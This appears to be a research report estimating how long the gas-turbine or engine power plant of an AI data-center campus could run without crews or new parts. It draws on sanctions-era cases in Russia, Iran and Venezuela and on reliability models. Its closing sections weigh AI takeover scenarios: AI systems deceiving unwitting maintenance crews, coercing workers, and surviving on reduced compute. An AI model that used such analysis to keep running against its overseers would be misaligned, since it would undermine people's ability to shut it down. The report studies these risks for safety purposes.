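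Owners could also reduce wear on their turbines by running them less. From 2022 to the end of 2024, a power company could ask the grid operator to start its foreign turbines last if it accepted a cut of up to 10% in its capacity payments. Interfax's *Mechanism to preserve resources of foreign power turbines not extended* (2025) reports that companies showed little interest in continuing the scheme, and that the head of the grid operator took this as a sign that the situation was not critical. Of the fleet's 22 GW, 13 GW had used less than half of its normal life, so many owners may not yet have faced the hardest repairs.

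American turbine parts kept reaching Russia despite sanctions until February 2023, according to Mind.ua's *Russian gas exports at risk due to lack of spare parts*. In 2017, Siemens turbines reached Crimea, where European sanctions barred them. The Moscow Times (2017) doubted they would ever run, because nobody could count on Siemens for specialists, software or parts. All of them were in service by 2019, though a new turbine needs few replacement parts in its first years.

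Most of this evidence comes from companies and officials with reasons to report success, and other reports are less favorable. Turboservice, which repairs Siemens and GE parts, has fully booked workshops, according to www1.ru (2026). Replacing the foreign turbines is also slow. *Replacement of General Electric Turbines in Russia Stalls* (www1.ru, 2026) reports that Russia planned to build only seven gas turbines in 2026 and that the factory was late with four. New Russian turbines are ready to run only about 70% of the time, compared with 95% for foreign ones, according to www1.ru. If old Western turbines still reach 95% without their manufacturers' support, they are more dependable than new Russian ones with factory support.

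The government and the owners now disagree about how long repair can continue. The power company T Plus wants a state program to replace foreign turbines and thinks the decision has to come before 2030. In December 2026, an Energy Ministry official rejected the idea because Russian companies can repair the existing machines. An analyst quoted by Lenta.ru (2026) thinks repair loses money but replacement would probably not pay for itself either.

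### Iran: a turbine industry built before the latest sanctions

Iran learned to build turbines while Western companies were still willing to teach it. From 2001, the Iranian power-plant builder MAPNA signed licensing and technology-transfer agreements that covered turbines, blades and vanes. *Why Iran's Gas Turbine Export to Russia Marks Strategic Shift* (Kesic, 2025) describes MAPNA's MGT-70 turbine as a reverse-engineered Siemens V94.2. But the agreements gave MAPNA training and designs that a company with only a worn blade to copy would lack.

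Iran's power plants do most of their overhauls between October and May, so the turbines are available when demand for air conditioning peaks. Sanctions made it hard to import parts, so the Energy Ministry turned to local manufacturers, according to Financial Tribune. MAPNA Power Services, the MAPNA group's maintenance company, lists 121 units that it has overhauled or given a hot gas path inspection. Another company, which repairs power plants for the state, told the news agency ANA that restoring hot parts saves Iran $200 million a year.

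None of these figures measures how long Iranian parts last or how often the turbines break down. Exports are slightly better evidence of quality. *Iran delivers high efficiency gas turbines to Russia* (Aris, 2025) reports that MAPNA has sold MGT-70s to Iraq and Syria, and that in September 2025 it delivered the first one to Russia under a 2022 deal for 40. But Russia had few other sellers to choose from.

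Iran still has serious power shortages. In August 2025, the state broadcaster Press TV (2025) reported a shortfall of about 15,000 MW at peak demand and blamed limited investment and long construction times for power plants. The main cause appears to be that demand has grown faster than Iran has built plants, though poorly maintained turbines may add to the shortage.

### Venezuela: unpaid bills and stripped turbines

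Venezuela had 36,000 MW of power plants in May 2026 but could use less than 13,000 MW. Its fuel-burning plants supplied about 2,500 MW, or 13% of their capacity, according to Parraga, Guanipa and Nava (2026) in *Power suppliers hesitate as Venezuela seeks grid repairs without payment guarantees*. An executive from an equipment supplier told them nobody had properly repaired the plants in ten years.

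Venezuela ran out of money before sanctions cut off parts. It expanded its fuel-burning plants until 2013 and left billions of dollars in unpaid bills. Some contractors took legal action, and none did further work in the following years. IHS Markit found that about 4 GW added between 2009 and 2013 was later out of service.

The causes combined at Termozulia, a power plant near Maracaibo. Argus cites an April 2019 report by the state power company, Corpoelec, that blamed a shortage of gas and diesel, turbines damaged by lack of maintenance, and unfinished work that Corpoelec could not pay for. US sanctions then blocked imported parts. A Corpoelec official said GE and Siemens refused to sell because of the sanctions and the debts. The plant, rated at 1.3 GW, could generate at most 300 MW in April 2019 and was down to 45 MW in June.

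Corpoelec tried to save the Termozulia plant by bringing in other turbines. In 2018, it took one from a steelworks and had it running by October. The turbine broke down in December because it was incompatible with key components at the plant. A union official critical of the government told Argus that the installers had not read the manuals. To replace the broken turbine, Corpoelec dismantled a 171 MW GE turbine near Caracas that still partly worked. It also stripped parts from the Bachaquero plant, which had never entered service, without being sure they would fit. Argus' *Venezuela patching up power grid* (2019) adds that thousands of technicians had left Corpoelec as people emigrated.

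These efforts kept part of the plant running. Global Energy Monitor's *Termozulia power station* puts the plant's output in 2019 and 2020 at 290–436 MW from only three units, roughly a quarter of its capacity. GE Vernova engineers who inspected Venezuela's turbines in 2026 found them in poor condition because the local staff could not do the maintenance that manufacturers require. But according to La Verdad's *GE Vernova reconoce deterioro del SEN por falta de mantenimiento* (2026), the head of GE Vernova's Venezuelan business also said that visiting technicians were impressed by how the staff kept machines running without the specified parts.

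Events in Venezuela in 2026 showed that lack of money can hold up repairs even when sanctions are easing and manufacturers are willing to work. Washington began to ease sanctions after President Maduro lost power in January, and GE Vernova signed a repair agreement in September. By late October, the company had finished planning and chosen contractors, but its chief executive said it would not start the repairs until Venezuela paid, according to La Verdad. In November, Sputnik's *Venezuela Agrees With Siemens on Restoring Energy Infrastructure* (2026) reported a similar agreement with Siemens Energy.

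Bad fuel alone can cause large losses. The turbines at Iraq's Najibiya plant, which had a service contract with GE, sometimes burned heavy fuel oil. GE estimated that better hot parts would let each turbine run up to three more months a year on this fuel. A campus that burns clean pipeline gas avoids most of this problem.

### Which lessons carry over to an AI campus?

The Russian experience suggests that a campus could keep its turbines running for some time after the manufacturer left if it still had a capable crew. The campus would need its own copies of the manuals, drawings and software before the manufacturer cut off access, and it would have to prepare quickly for the next large service. Kvadra needed about a year to prepare its first LM6000 overhaul, more than a third of a 25,000-hour interval if the turbine runs continuously.

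Kvadra also had help that a single campus would lack. It belongs to a state nuclear company, has 19 foreign turbines to learn from, and worked with several Russian partners. Russia also has a jet engine industry, with foundries that can cast turbine blades. An isolated campus would have to buy such help, and its money would be of little use if the companies it needed refused to sell. A campus that lost only the manufacturer's support could still hire independent companies elsewhere.

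Most of the Russian evidence also concerns large heavy-duty turbines, including many units of a few Siemens models. The Voronezh overhaul involved a jet-derived turbine, the type common at AI campuses, but one success doesn't show how many such machines would perform over several years.

Running at lower load could be easier for a campus than for a public power company. Russian owners could hold turbines in reserve because other plants on the grid covered the demand. An off-grid campus has no other plants to rely on, but it can switch off some of its chips. If it cut its computing by a sixth, it could run its turbines at roughly the load of the GE 6B, or shut some of them down to save their remaining operating hours.

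Stripping turbines for parts works best when the machines are identical and the donor has run much less than the others. If all the LM2500s on a campus had run for 20,000 hours, a hot section taken from one would have only 5,000 hours left in its normal interval, or about seven months of continuous running. A hot section from a backup turbine that had hardly run could have nearly three years left.

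All three countries still had people at their plants. Even after thousands of technicians left Corpoelec, those who remained could change a filter, fix a leak or improvise a part. We therefore can't tell from these cases how long an unattended plant would last, but one that had lost both its crew and the manufacturer's support would almost certainly do worse.

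## How long would a whole campus keep its power without crews, new parts or both?

With its crew but no new hot-section parts, a 200 MW turbine plant could probably power a campus for about two to four years. Without a crew, it would probably fall short of full load after three weeks to four months. Losing the parts supply too would make little difference in so short a time. These estimates come from model plants and depend mainly on how often a machine stops for a reason that needs a person on site.

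### The two model plants

Pandey and colleagues describe two ways to supply a data center that needs 200 MW. One plant has nine 30 MW aeroderivative turbines. Seven run at about 95% of capacity, the eighth starts if one of them fails, and the ninth stays in reserve. The other plant has 26 piston engines of 11 MW each. Normally 23 run at about 80% of capacity, but 19 can meet the demand at nearly full capacity.

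The calculations assume that gas keeps flowing, every machine can deliver its rated power and the campus needs a constant 200 MW. The results are illustrations and don't predict how long any particular campus would last. Hot weather alone can change them, because turbines lose power in warm air. Pandey and colleagues note that a plant in the American Southwest may need 10 or 11 turbines for the same reserve.

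### Crews but no new parts

Suppose the crew stays and oil, filters, sensors and other small items keep arriving, but nobody will supply or repair hot-section parts. Nine new hot sections, each with a recommended life of 25,000 hours, have 225,000 hours in total. Running seven turbines all year uses 61,320 of those hours (7 × 8,760). If the crew rotates the turbines so that all nine wear equally, the hot sections reach the end of their recommended life after 3.7 years.

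| Situation | Time until the hot sections reach their limit |
|---|---|
| Nine new hot sections, full load | 3.7 years |
| Nine half-worn hot sections, full load | 1.8 years |
| Nine new hot sections and two spares, full load | 4.5 years |
| Nine new hot sections, half load with four turbines running | 6.4 years |
| Nine new hot sections that last only 15,000 hours, full load | 2.2 years |
| Nine new hot sections that last 50,000 hours, full load | 7.3 years |

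Actual hot-section life varies widely. At a 2025 meeting, some LM2500 owners said their hot-section parts had fallen well short of 25,000 hours, while others said theirs had lasted nearly 50,000, according to Combined Cycle Journal's *2025 WTUI Recap*. The 15,000 hours in the table is an assumed bad case. GE Vernova told the owners that the intervals are meant to show how long an engine can keep running after passing a borescope inspection.

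Each spare hot section adds about five months at full load. With nine spares, the plant could run until its next limit, the major overhaul. GE Vernova gave the owners an overhaul interval of 48,000 hours, which nine new engines would reach after seven years. At VBR Turbine Partners' quoted prices, overhauling nine LM2500 hot sections costs €5–11 million, or no more than about two days' revenue from 200 MW of computing. Buying nine new ones would cost more, but an AI company could still easily afford them. It would have to order them long before it needed them.

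Lower demand also saves running hours if the crew switches some turbines off. Running all nine at part load would use up hours faster than that, and the lighter load might not reduce wear enough to make up for it. Owners of the larger LM6000 discussed premature wear in the first turbine stage of engines that ran at low load.

Stripping one turbine to repair another saves running hours that the plant would otherwise lose. If a turbine's compressor failed with 15,000 hours left in its hot section, moving the hot section to another turbine would preserve about three months of full-load running for the plant. This doesn't add to the 225,000 hours, because that total already includes every hot section.

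Such breakdowns are rare but could matter over several years. Combined Cycle Journal's *WTUI* summarizes records for 2009–2013 from ORAP, the reliability database. Among engines that ran most of the time, a fault forced an LM2500 out of its enclosure about once every 116,000 running hours, and an LM6000 about once every 73,000. At those rates, the model plant would have about two such removals with LM2500s before it used up its 225,000 hours, or about three if its engines had to be removed as often as LM6000s.

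The plant can lose two turbines and still supply full load. If removals came at random and no depot returned an engine, the chance of losing a third turbine within the 3.7 years would be about 30% at the LM2500's removal rate and 60% at the LM6000's. A depot might repair some engines with used parts, but depot repairs can be slow even in normal times. Some owners at the 2025 meeting reported that engines had been at a depot for more than a year.

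The crew could also keep running the turbines past 25,000 hours. In the earlier model of overdue maintenance, the third failure among the nine hot sections would come after about eight years. By then, the lack of overhauls would probably have caused other failures that stopped some turbines.

The engine plant would run out of spark plugs first. Nineteen engines running all year run for a combined 166,440 hours. If a new set of plugs lasts 2,000 to 5,000 hours, the sets in the plant's 26 engines would last about four to nine months. With about 70 extra sets of 5,000-hour plugs, the plant could run for 2.8 years, until the cylinder heads and piston rings came due at 18,000 hours. For 20-cylinder engines, those extra sets would contain about 1,400 plugs, which would fit in a small storeroom.

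### No crews

Without a crew, breakdowns limit the plant's output before worn hot sections do. If a machine stops because of a fault the control room can't clear, it stays off, and the plant runs on the rest.

The basic calculation assumes that all the machines run from the start, that they fail independently and that each has the same constant failure rate. As before, M is a machine's average running time between stops that need a person on site. Nine turbines together fail nine times as often as one, so the first is lost after M ÷ 9 hours on average. The second failure comes M ÷ 8 hours later, and the third M ÷ 7 hours after that. Only six turbines are then left, which is too few for full load. In general, if a plant has n machines and needs k of them, the expected time until it has too few is

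T = M × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n)

ReliaWiki's *K out of n Systems* applies this formula to a web host that needs three of its five servers. Each server runs for an average of 37,000 hours before it fails, and the service runs for an average of 29,000 hours.

The sum is 0.38 for the model turbine plant and 0.36 for the model engine plant. On average, either plant would therefore become unable to carry full load in less than half the time a single machine would typically run. If M were 3,000 hours, the turbines would carry full load for about 47 days and the engines for about 45.

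Both plants could carry half the load for much longer, because that takes only four turbines or ten engines. The sum is then about 1.0 for both plants. With M at 3,000 hours, the turbines could supply 100 MW for about four months.

The best public data on failure rates for machines like these come from a study for the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, *Distributed Energy Resource (DER) Reliability for Backup Electric Power Systems* (Marqusee and Stringer, 2023). In that study, gas turbines above 5 MW ran for an average of 3,250 hours between failures, and gas engines above 800 kW for 2,300. INNIO reports less favorable figures for its own engines in *Multi-scale digital twins & AI analytics for lifecycle insights* (Whittaker, Brighenti and colleagues, 2025), which describes a fleet that ran for only about 600 hours between failures.

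The table treats every one of these failures as needing a person, although the averages probably include some that a remote restart could have fixed. The ranges in brackets use Marqusee and Stringer's high and low failure rates.

| Plant | Average hours between failures | Full load lasts | Half load lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbines | 3,250 (2,990–3,660) | 51 days (47–58) | 135 days (124–152) |
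| Engines | 2,300 (1,840–2,900) | 34 days (28–43) | 98 days (79–124) |
| Engines, INNIO fleet | 600 | 9 days | 26 days |

Engines in INNIO's fleet took an average of only 5.4 hours to return to service after a failure, so many of the faults were probably small. But with no crew to fix it, even a small fault could stop an engine permanently.

The brackets understate the uncertainty. The national laboratory's study uses turbine and engine data that a project collected between 2000 and 2002. *Distributed generation database*, the project's report, covers 121 units of several kinds, 1.67 million running hours and 2,991 outages. Even the larger turbines (5–20 MW) and larger engines (0.8–3 MW) were smaller than those in the model plants. The engines also ran less than half the time. Marqusee and Stringer meant their figures for grid outages of up to two weeks, and applying them to several months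 assumes that the failure rate would not rise.

An average also hides how much one plant might differ from another. The probability that at least k of the n machines can still run after t hours is

R(t) = the sum, from i = k to n, of C(n,i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, with p = exp(−t/M)

Here p is the chance that one machine can still run, and C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i machines out of n. The next table uses 3,250 hours for the turbines and 2,300 for the engines.

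| Days without a crew | Turbines, full load | Turbines, half load | Engines, full load | Engines, half load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | Over 99% | 60% | Over 99% |
| 60 | 32% | 94% | 3% | 96% |
| 90 | 10% | 77% | Under 1% | 60%, if the spark plugs last |

How long a plant can supply full load is more predictable when it has many small machines. The engine plant is unlikely to fall below full load in the first two weeks and almost certain to have done so by the end of two months. Chance matters more in a plant with only nine turbines, and about one such plant in ten would still supply full load after three months.

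If technicians came to the turbine plant only once a week and repaired everything that had stopped, the chance of losing full load between two visits would be less than 1%.

These results are worse than the figures plant designers use, because designers assume that somebody will repair each machine. Chaaban and colleagues calculate that two spare units are enough for 99.9% availability if each unit is available at least 97% of the time. With p set to 97%, the formula for R(t) shows that the nine turbines could supply full load 99.8% of the time, falling short for about 17 hours a year. Without repairs, the same two spares last 51 days on average.

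In a simulation by Whittaker and colleagues, an engine plant with two spare units had a 30% chance of missing the 99.9% availability target in a given year, even with repairs.

### Oil and spark plugs could stop the engines sooner

A lack of lubricating oil could also stop the engine plant, which would burn about 1,100 liters a day. Suppose each engine could lose 750 liters before its protection system stopped it, a figure scaled up from the earlier example of a 4.5 MW engine. Without automatic refilling, the whole plant would then stop after about 18 days. Running at full load for the expected 34 days would take about 37,000 liters, including the oil already in the engines.

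Spark plugs are the next limit, because even new ones could wear out after about 83 days. That is later than the expected loss of full load but earlier than the 98 days for half load. With the longest-lasting plugs, breakdowns would probably stop the plant before the plugs wore out.

If the crews left suddenly, the campus would keep its power for less time. If the spark plugs' ages were evenly spread and each set lasted 2,000 hours, eight engines would reach that limit within 26 days, leaving only 18 engines below it. Some engines would keep running with worn plugs, but others would break down in the meantime.

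### Neither crews nor new parts

At first, losing both crews and parts would be hardly worse than losing only the crews. A new hot section is useless without a crew to install it, and most early failures would not involve the hot section. At the LM2500's rate of one forced removal every 116,000 hours, only about one in 36 turbine failures in the model would require removing the engine.

Spare parts would matter once a crew returned. After four months without a crew, the turbine plant would typically have lost about five of its nine turbines. With a stock of sensors, valves, circuit cards and hoses, a returning crew might restart most of them. It could then run the plant for years on the remaining hot-section life, because four months at full load uses only about 9% of the original 225,000 hours. Without those small parts, the crew would have to take them from other stopped turbines.

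Cheap spares may therefore be worth more to an isolated campus than their price suggests. In the LM2500 records for 2013, fuel valves and control equipment were the most common causes of forced outages, and repairs to either usually took less than five hours.

### Which assumptions matter most?

The average running time between stops that need a person, M, matters most. Doubling M doubles every duration in the basic model, and plausible values of M differ by much more than a factor of two. The table shows results for the turbine plant with one assumption changed at a time.

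| Assumption | Full load lasts | Half load lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model, a stop needing a person every 3,250 hours | 51 days | 135 days |
| A stop needing a person every 1,500 hours | 24 days | 62 days |
| Remote restarts end half of all stops | 103 days | 270 days |
| Only the turbines needed run, and the rest wait switched off | 58 days | 203 days |
| One turbine is already out when the crew leaves | 36 days | 120 days |
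| A plant-wide failure occurs once a year on average | 47 days | 110 days |
| The failure rate doubles after three months and keeps rising | 40 days | 88 days |

The figure of 1,500 running hours per forced outage is a rough estimate from the ORAP records. LM2500s in the database ran for about 3.5 million hours over five years, an average of about 700,000 a year, and had 477 forced outages in 2013. That count includes failed starts and problems outside the plant, and many of the turbines started far more often than a campus turbine would.

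**Remote restarts.** GE (2015), which then owned Jenbacher's engine business, said its experts could reset an engine and adjust its settings remotely in 50% of cases. Jenbacher's *myplant Remote Engine Operation* now lets customers start and stop engines, change their output and clear alarms from anywhere. The share may be similar for turbines. In the 2013 records, about 44% of LM6000 outages from the ten most common causes started outside the plant or in the exhaust-cleaning equipment. Many of these might have needed only a restart, although some external problems required repairs to power lines or substations.

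If stops occurred every 1,500 hours, as recorded, and remote restarts ended half of them, M would be 3,000 hours, close to the value in the basic model. But the 50% figure comes from GE's advertising for a service and covers all the irregularities GE investigated, not just shutdowns. An operator who clears an alarm without finding its cause can also turn a small fault into a large one.

**Keeping spare turbines switched off** until they're needed extends the expected run time, because a turbine that isn't running can't wear out a bearing or trip. If seven turbines run and two wait, the expected time at full load rises from 0.38 M to 0.43 M. The gain is much larger at half load, where five turbines can wait from the start.

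The waiting machines must start when needed, and GE Vernova's *LM6000 power plants* gives a start reliability of more than 99%. At that rate, failed starts would shorten the model plant's run by less than half a day on average. GE Vernova advised LM2500 owners to run a peaking turbine briefly at full speed without load if it had been off for a month or more. Operators could do this from a control room. Heaters can prevent condensation while a turbine is idle.

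The basic model's worst error is probably its assumption that turbines fail independently. Turbines may share a gas line, a fuel compressor, a transformer or a control network, and a failure in any of these could stop several at once. In 2013, transformer failures with unknown causes affected seven LM2500s at two sites. Replacing one transformer at an LM6000 plant took more than 5,000 hours, or about seven months.

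The turbines also share the same load. If swings in AI demand cracked a part in one, identical turbines beside it might develop the same crack soon afterward. When one turbine trips, the others have to replace its power within seconds unless batteries fill the gap or the campus cuts its demand. If they can't, they may trip too. Chaaban and colleagues therefore include fast load-shedding in their data center design.

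Faults that disable the whole plant at once matter more the longer the plant would otherwise last. An average of one such fault a year would shorten the expected time at full load by only four days, but it would make a plan to run unattended for a whole year very risky. That rate is an assumption, because the records don't include how often such faults occur.

**Ageing and poor maintenance.** Well-maintained emergency diesel generators run for about 1,100 hours between failures. A poorly maintained group in Hong Kong averaged only 61 hours, according to Marqusee and Stringer. Those generators used older technology and a different fuel, and had probably been neglected for years, so a freshly serviced gas turbine should deteriorate much more slowly. But sensors won't catch every fault in time. GE Vernova told LM2500 owners that bearing failures, mostly caused by hard particles in the oil, have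 no reliable warning sign.

If each turbine is available 97% of the time, there is a 24% chance that at least one of the nine is out of service on the day the crew leaves. Starting with one turbine out means the plant can carry full load for 15 fewer days. An operator that expected the crew to leave could gain time by finishing repairs first.

If all the turbines ran, adding a tenth would extend full-load operation by only 14 days, and an eleventh by another 12. Running at full load for an average of a year would take about 25 turbines, with 18 of them switched off at first.

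An owner has little commercial reason to buy that many. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) estimates that raising uptime from 90% to 99% is worth about $0.20 per kilowatt-hour in additional computing. Each further step, such as from 99% to 99.9%, is worth about a tenth as much as the one before.

The model gives much longer times with the more favorable values for both M and standby. If remote restarts ended half of all stops and the spare turbines stayed off until needed, the plant would hold full load for about 116 days and half load for 13 months. Shared failures and ageing would probably shorten the 13-month figure considerably.

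### Using less power or connecting to the grid

A campus can gain time by cutting its demand before it has to. If it dropped to 100 MW on the day the crew left and ran only four turbines at a time, it would last nearly seven months at the basic failure rate, compared with four and a half if it kept all nine running.

Even a small cut in demand helps if it lets the plant run on one turbine fewer. Newkirk and colleagues model computers with eight AI chips that draw 7.3 kW on average and up to 8.5 kW at their peak. If the 200 MW campus limited its demand by the same ratio, it would need about 172 MW, which six turbines can supply. Starting with all nine running, the expected time the plant could meet demand would rise from 51 to 74 days. The chips would run more slowly at busy moments, but none would have to be switched off. In hot weather, the campus might need eight turbines instead of seven,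 and full load would then last only 32 days.

Backup diesel generators would add little time. Newkirk and colleagues include enough of them in their off-grid gas plants to power the whole facility during maintenance and breakdowns. But supplying 200 MW this way would burn more than a million liters of diesel a day, so the generators would soon need fuel deliveries.

A grid connection could help more than any of these measures. The US grid supplies power about 99.93% of the time, according to Pandey and colleagues. If it could carry the whole campus, the turbines would need to run only about six hours a year. A 100 MW connection would leave the turbines with half the load, which they could carry for about 135 days in the basic model. The campus would then depend on the utility's crews and spare parts instead of its own, and the utility could disconnect it.

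## Could robots and AI take over the work, and what would that mean for AI risk?

By late 2026, software did much of the diagnosis at gas plants, and robots did a growing number of individual inspection and repair tasks, but people still did almost all the physical work. Researchers disagree about how much this reliance on workers protects people from AI systems that act against human wishes. Such systems could not run for long if everyone stopped working, but maintenance crews are small and might keep working without knowing they were helping these systems.

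| Work | In routine use | Trials and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and planning | Remote monitoring, fault warnings, forecasts of repair work | A large plant that runs itself |
| Light manual tasks | Robots that inspect generators | Robots that patrol a plant and work its controls, blade repair through an inspection port |
| Heavy disassembly | Cranes and lifting fixtures that people operate | A robot arm that removes burners |
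| Depot repair | Robots that scan turbine discs | A robot that files compressor blades |
| Parts manufacture | Robots that machine parts, coat blades and check welds | AI that helps run turbine production |

### Diagnosis and planning

Planning is mostly work with data and documents, so AI can take it over more easily than repairs. *Picture Perfect* (Schupak, 2022) describes the "encyclopedic" documentation that GE's crews need to service a large turbine. An AI model can draft such documents, schedule the work and order the parts.

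The reported gains are modest so far. The Pioneer's *GE Aerospace taps AI to cut engine maintenance turnaround time* (2026) quotes a company executive saying that forecasting shortens work on an aircraft engine by about five days. That is about 4% of the 120 days PROENERGY guarantees for a major overhaul. Europa Press' *Shanghai Electric integra IA industrial en la fabricación de turbinas de gas* (2026) reports that Shanghai Electric, a Chinese turbine maker, also uses AI to manufacture and service large gas turbines.

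The best-known attempt to build a plant that runs itself is T-Point 2, a 566 MW combined-cycle plant at Mitsubishi's factory in Takasago, Japan. In 2020, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *World's Most Efficient Power Plant is Synced to the Grid* called it "poised" to become the first autonomous plant of its kind. In 2021, Mitsubishi Power's *Inside the World's Smartest Power Plant* said the company was testing more than 20 new digital tools there and still described autonomy as a goal. Mitsubishi Power's *Overview and Validation Status of T-Point 2 Demonstration Facility Gas Turbines* describes long-term trials of off-site control, as well as software that shortens start-ups and adjusts the plant's settings automatically, but it does not claim that the plant runs itself.

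Even if T-Point 2 succeeded completely, it would automate only the operators' work. Mechanics would still have to change filters, fix leaks and replace burners.

### Light manual tasks

Several companies have tested robots that could take over the daily round. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *EX ROVR "ASCENT", the autonomous, explosion-proof, plant inspection robot* describes a tracked machine with cameras and an arm. The robot climbed stairs, mapped its surroundings and collected data on automatic patrols during a two-month trial at a power plant in Singapore in early 2025. It also operated a control panel in a three-month trial at a French test site. The company has delivered the robot to several customers since 2022, but it runs for only two hours on a two-hour charge, according to Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *EX ROVR Q&A*. A plant would need at least two for constant cover. GE Vernova is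 working with the Swiss company ANYbotics to send readings from legged robots to its maintenance software.

Patrol robots find faults earlier but repair few of them. A robot that can pull levers could probably switch a turbine's oil flow to a second filter when the first one clogs. To replace the clogged filter, it would have to open the housing, lift out an oily cartridge and reseal the housing.

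Robots have inspected generators commercially for about a decade. GE's *Little robots boost reliability of big power plants* (2016) describes a contract to inspect 19 generators in Australia and New Zealand. Siemens Energy sells a similar service, in which a robot examines the generator with the rotor in place. This saves a crew days of disassembly, but technicians still have to bring the robot and set it up.

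Repairing a turbine from the inside is harder. *Robotic Boreblending*, by Alatorre, Nasser and colleagues, describes a robot with five degrees of freedom that reaches through a narrow inspection port and smooths damaged blades. Ordinary borescope work still depends on an inspector. In April, GE Aerospace (2026) introduced templates that guide inspectors through the job on one family of aircraft engines, making it faster and more consistent.

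A humanoid robot could in principle do many of these jobs with the same pair of hands. In 2025, humanoid robots loaded sheet-metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina and moved plastic bins in an American warehouse. These robots repeated a few movements in a tidy space, but a mechanic in a turbine enclosure has to reach around pipes, loosen a stuck fitting and notice if a thread feels wrong.

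### Heavy disassembly

Siemens used a Kawasaki robot to remove burners from a gas turbine at its Lausward plant in Düsseldorf. The robot can lift up to 1,000 kg and reach four meters, according to Robotics and Automation News' *Robot used to remove burner in gas-fired power plant*. Removing burners is only one step in a combustion inspection. For the rest of the work, Siemens Energy still advertises for technicians with hands-on experience of taking turbines apart, reassembling them and aligning their parts.

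A campus has little commercial reason to automate this work. Even Crusoe's 29 turbines would need only about ten large maintenance jobs a year, so a specialized robot would be idle most of the time.

### Depot repair and parts manufacture

Robots are more useful in depots because depots handle thousands of similar parts. GE Aerospace has used robots since late 2024 to scan the discs that hold turbine blades. *Dance of the White Light Robots* (Norris, 2026) reports that the company spent five years developing them, and that a person still decides whether to accept, repair or reject each disc. According to Aviation Week, the robot inspects a part in less than eight hours, compared with 8.5 to 12 hours for a trained inspector. The larger benefit is that the inspector can do other work in the meantime.

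Some repairs depend on touch. In February 2026, Hepher and Singh of Reuters reported that a technician at GE Aerospace's repair center in Singapore was teaching a robot to reshape worn compressor blades on a sanding belt, a job the technician had done for more than ten years. Each blade has to be accurate to a few thousandths of an inch, and until then people had done all of this work by hand. GE wants the site, which has 2,000 employees, to repair 33% more parts without expanding, but it would still depend on a large workforce.

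Other robots do a single step. Micropsi Industries, which sells robot software, says its product lets Siemens Energy automate filling hundreds of tiny holes in a turbine vane with solder paste. The holes are in different positions on each worn vane, so the robot has to find each one with a camera. *Automated Gas Turbine Blade Repairs* (Brough, Chekir and Laing, 2025) describes a blade repair system that uses cameras and fixed rules instead of AI.

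Turbine factories are also adding robots. In May 2026, GE Vernova agreed to buy Robotech Automation, a Canadian firm with about 35 employees that was already working at two of GE Vernova's American factories. Bigica (2026), in *GE Vernova Acquires Robotech Automation to Advance Robotics in Turbomachinery Manufacturing*, lists machining, blade coating and weld inspection as common uses of robots in the industry. None of this would let a factory or foundry make turbine parts without people.

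### Does dependence on people limit what AI systems could do?

The argument that AI's dependence on human maintenance limits the risk is strongest for human extinction. In 2025, the American research organization RAND published a study of whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, lists four requirements in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. An AI system would need to have extinction as a goal, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and carry on without human support. It would need to manage without that support because some people would survive the initial collapse, and it would have to keep acting against them. Vermeer's team concluded that the attempt would fail if any requirement were missing.

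Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, reaches a similar conclusion. In January 2026, she proposed that forecasters use "self-sufficient AI" as a milestone, meaning a population of AI systems and supporting machines that could keep growing if every human died. AI systems that killed everyone before reaching this point would also destroy themselves. In one of her examples of this, people still maintain the power plants.

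The evidence on gas plants indicates that a turbine campus without a crew would probably fall short of full load within three weeks to four months, and no robot on the market could do the crew's work. However, an AI system could do great harm in four months, and its dependence on maintenance crews gives it a reason to avoid a catastrophe only if it needs to keep running afterward.

Cotra rejects the broader claim that AI systems could not take control of the world while they depend on people to keep the power on. She thinks AI systems could plausibly rule while people still did important physical jobs for them. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that replied to RAND's study, argues that an AI system in control could order people to carry out its plans and would not need to hurry. Vermeer's article does not claim that depending on people would prevent AI systems from taking control.

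### Would people keep working?

Few people at the plant would have to cooperate. About half a dozen could keep a moderate-sized turbine plant running for weeks or months, and about 30 mechanics could do the planned maintenance on 500 piston engines. They wouldn't need to know what the chips are calculating, since their job is to check things like oil pressure and worn spark plugs. They often work for energy-service firms that have no role in the AI business. They would presumably keep working as long as their pay and spare parts arrived.

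Maintenance crews depend on many other people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss how many people it takes to sustain AI systems. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, thinks the number would stay in the tens of millions even if AI made all the important decisions. If a material comes from a mine in Chile, for example, somebody has to be there to do what the machines can't. Cotra also guesses that AI needs tens of millions of people today, but thinks automation could reduce the number sharply. Once it fell to thousands or hundreds, she says, coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to support an AI takeover.

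Both views can be right about gas plants, because the number of people needed depends on the period. Over decades, a turbine needs foundries, alloy makers and mines. But a 200 MW plant with a crew and small spare parts could run for about two to four years without new hot-section parts. During that time, it would still need the crew, their suppliers and the people who keep the gas flowing, who may number a few hundred rather than millions.

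Cotra and Lee also consider unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI system's instructions. Lee accepts that this could work a decade or more before robots can replace people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Workers at Germany's Leipheim plant already wear helmet cameras so that specialists elsewhere can advise them. With good instructions, a beginner could probably change a filter or a circuit card, but instructions would help much less with blade repair, which takes years of practice.

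Coercing technicians would probably work worse than paying them. Thousands of technicians left Venezuela's power company when conditions became bad, and its plants decayed. A resentful mechanic can also work carelessly, and reassembling a turbine incorrectly can destroy it.

If the owner or a government discovered that an AI system was deceiving people and acting against them, they could cut the campus's power within minutes by stopping the gas supply or opening the main circuit breakers. Withdrawing the maintenance crew would take weeks or months to have the same effect. The dependence on maintenance therefore adds little to people's control over a campus they can still switch off. It matters more if people have lost that ability but can still refuse to work.

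### Could a small share of the computing be enough?

An AI system that accepted less computing could last longer on the same machines. In the basic model from the earlier endurance estimates, which has nine turbines and no crew, the last usable turbine would fail after about a year on average. One turbine could supply 30 MW, or 15% of the campus's normal demand. If a fault also disabled the whole plant once a year on average, this time would fall to about seven and a half months.

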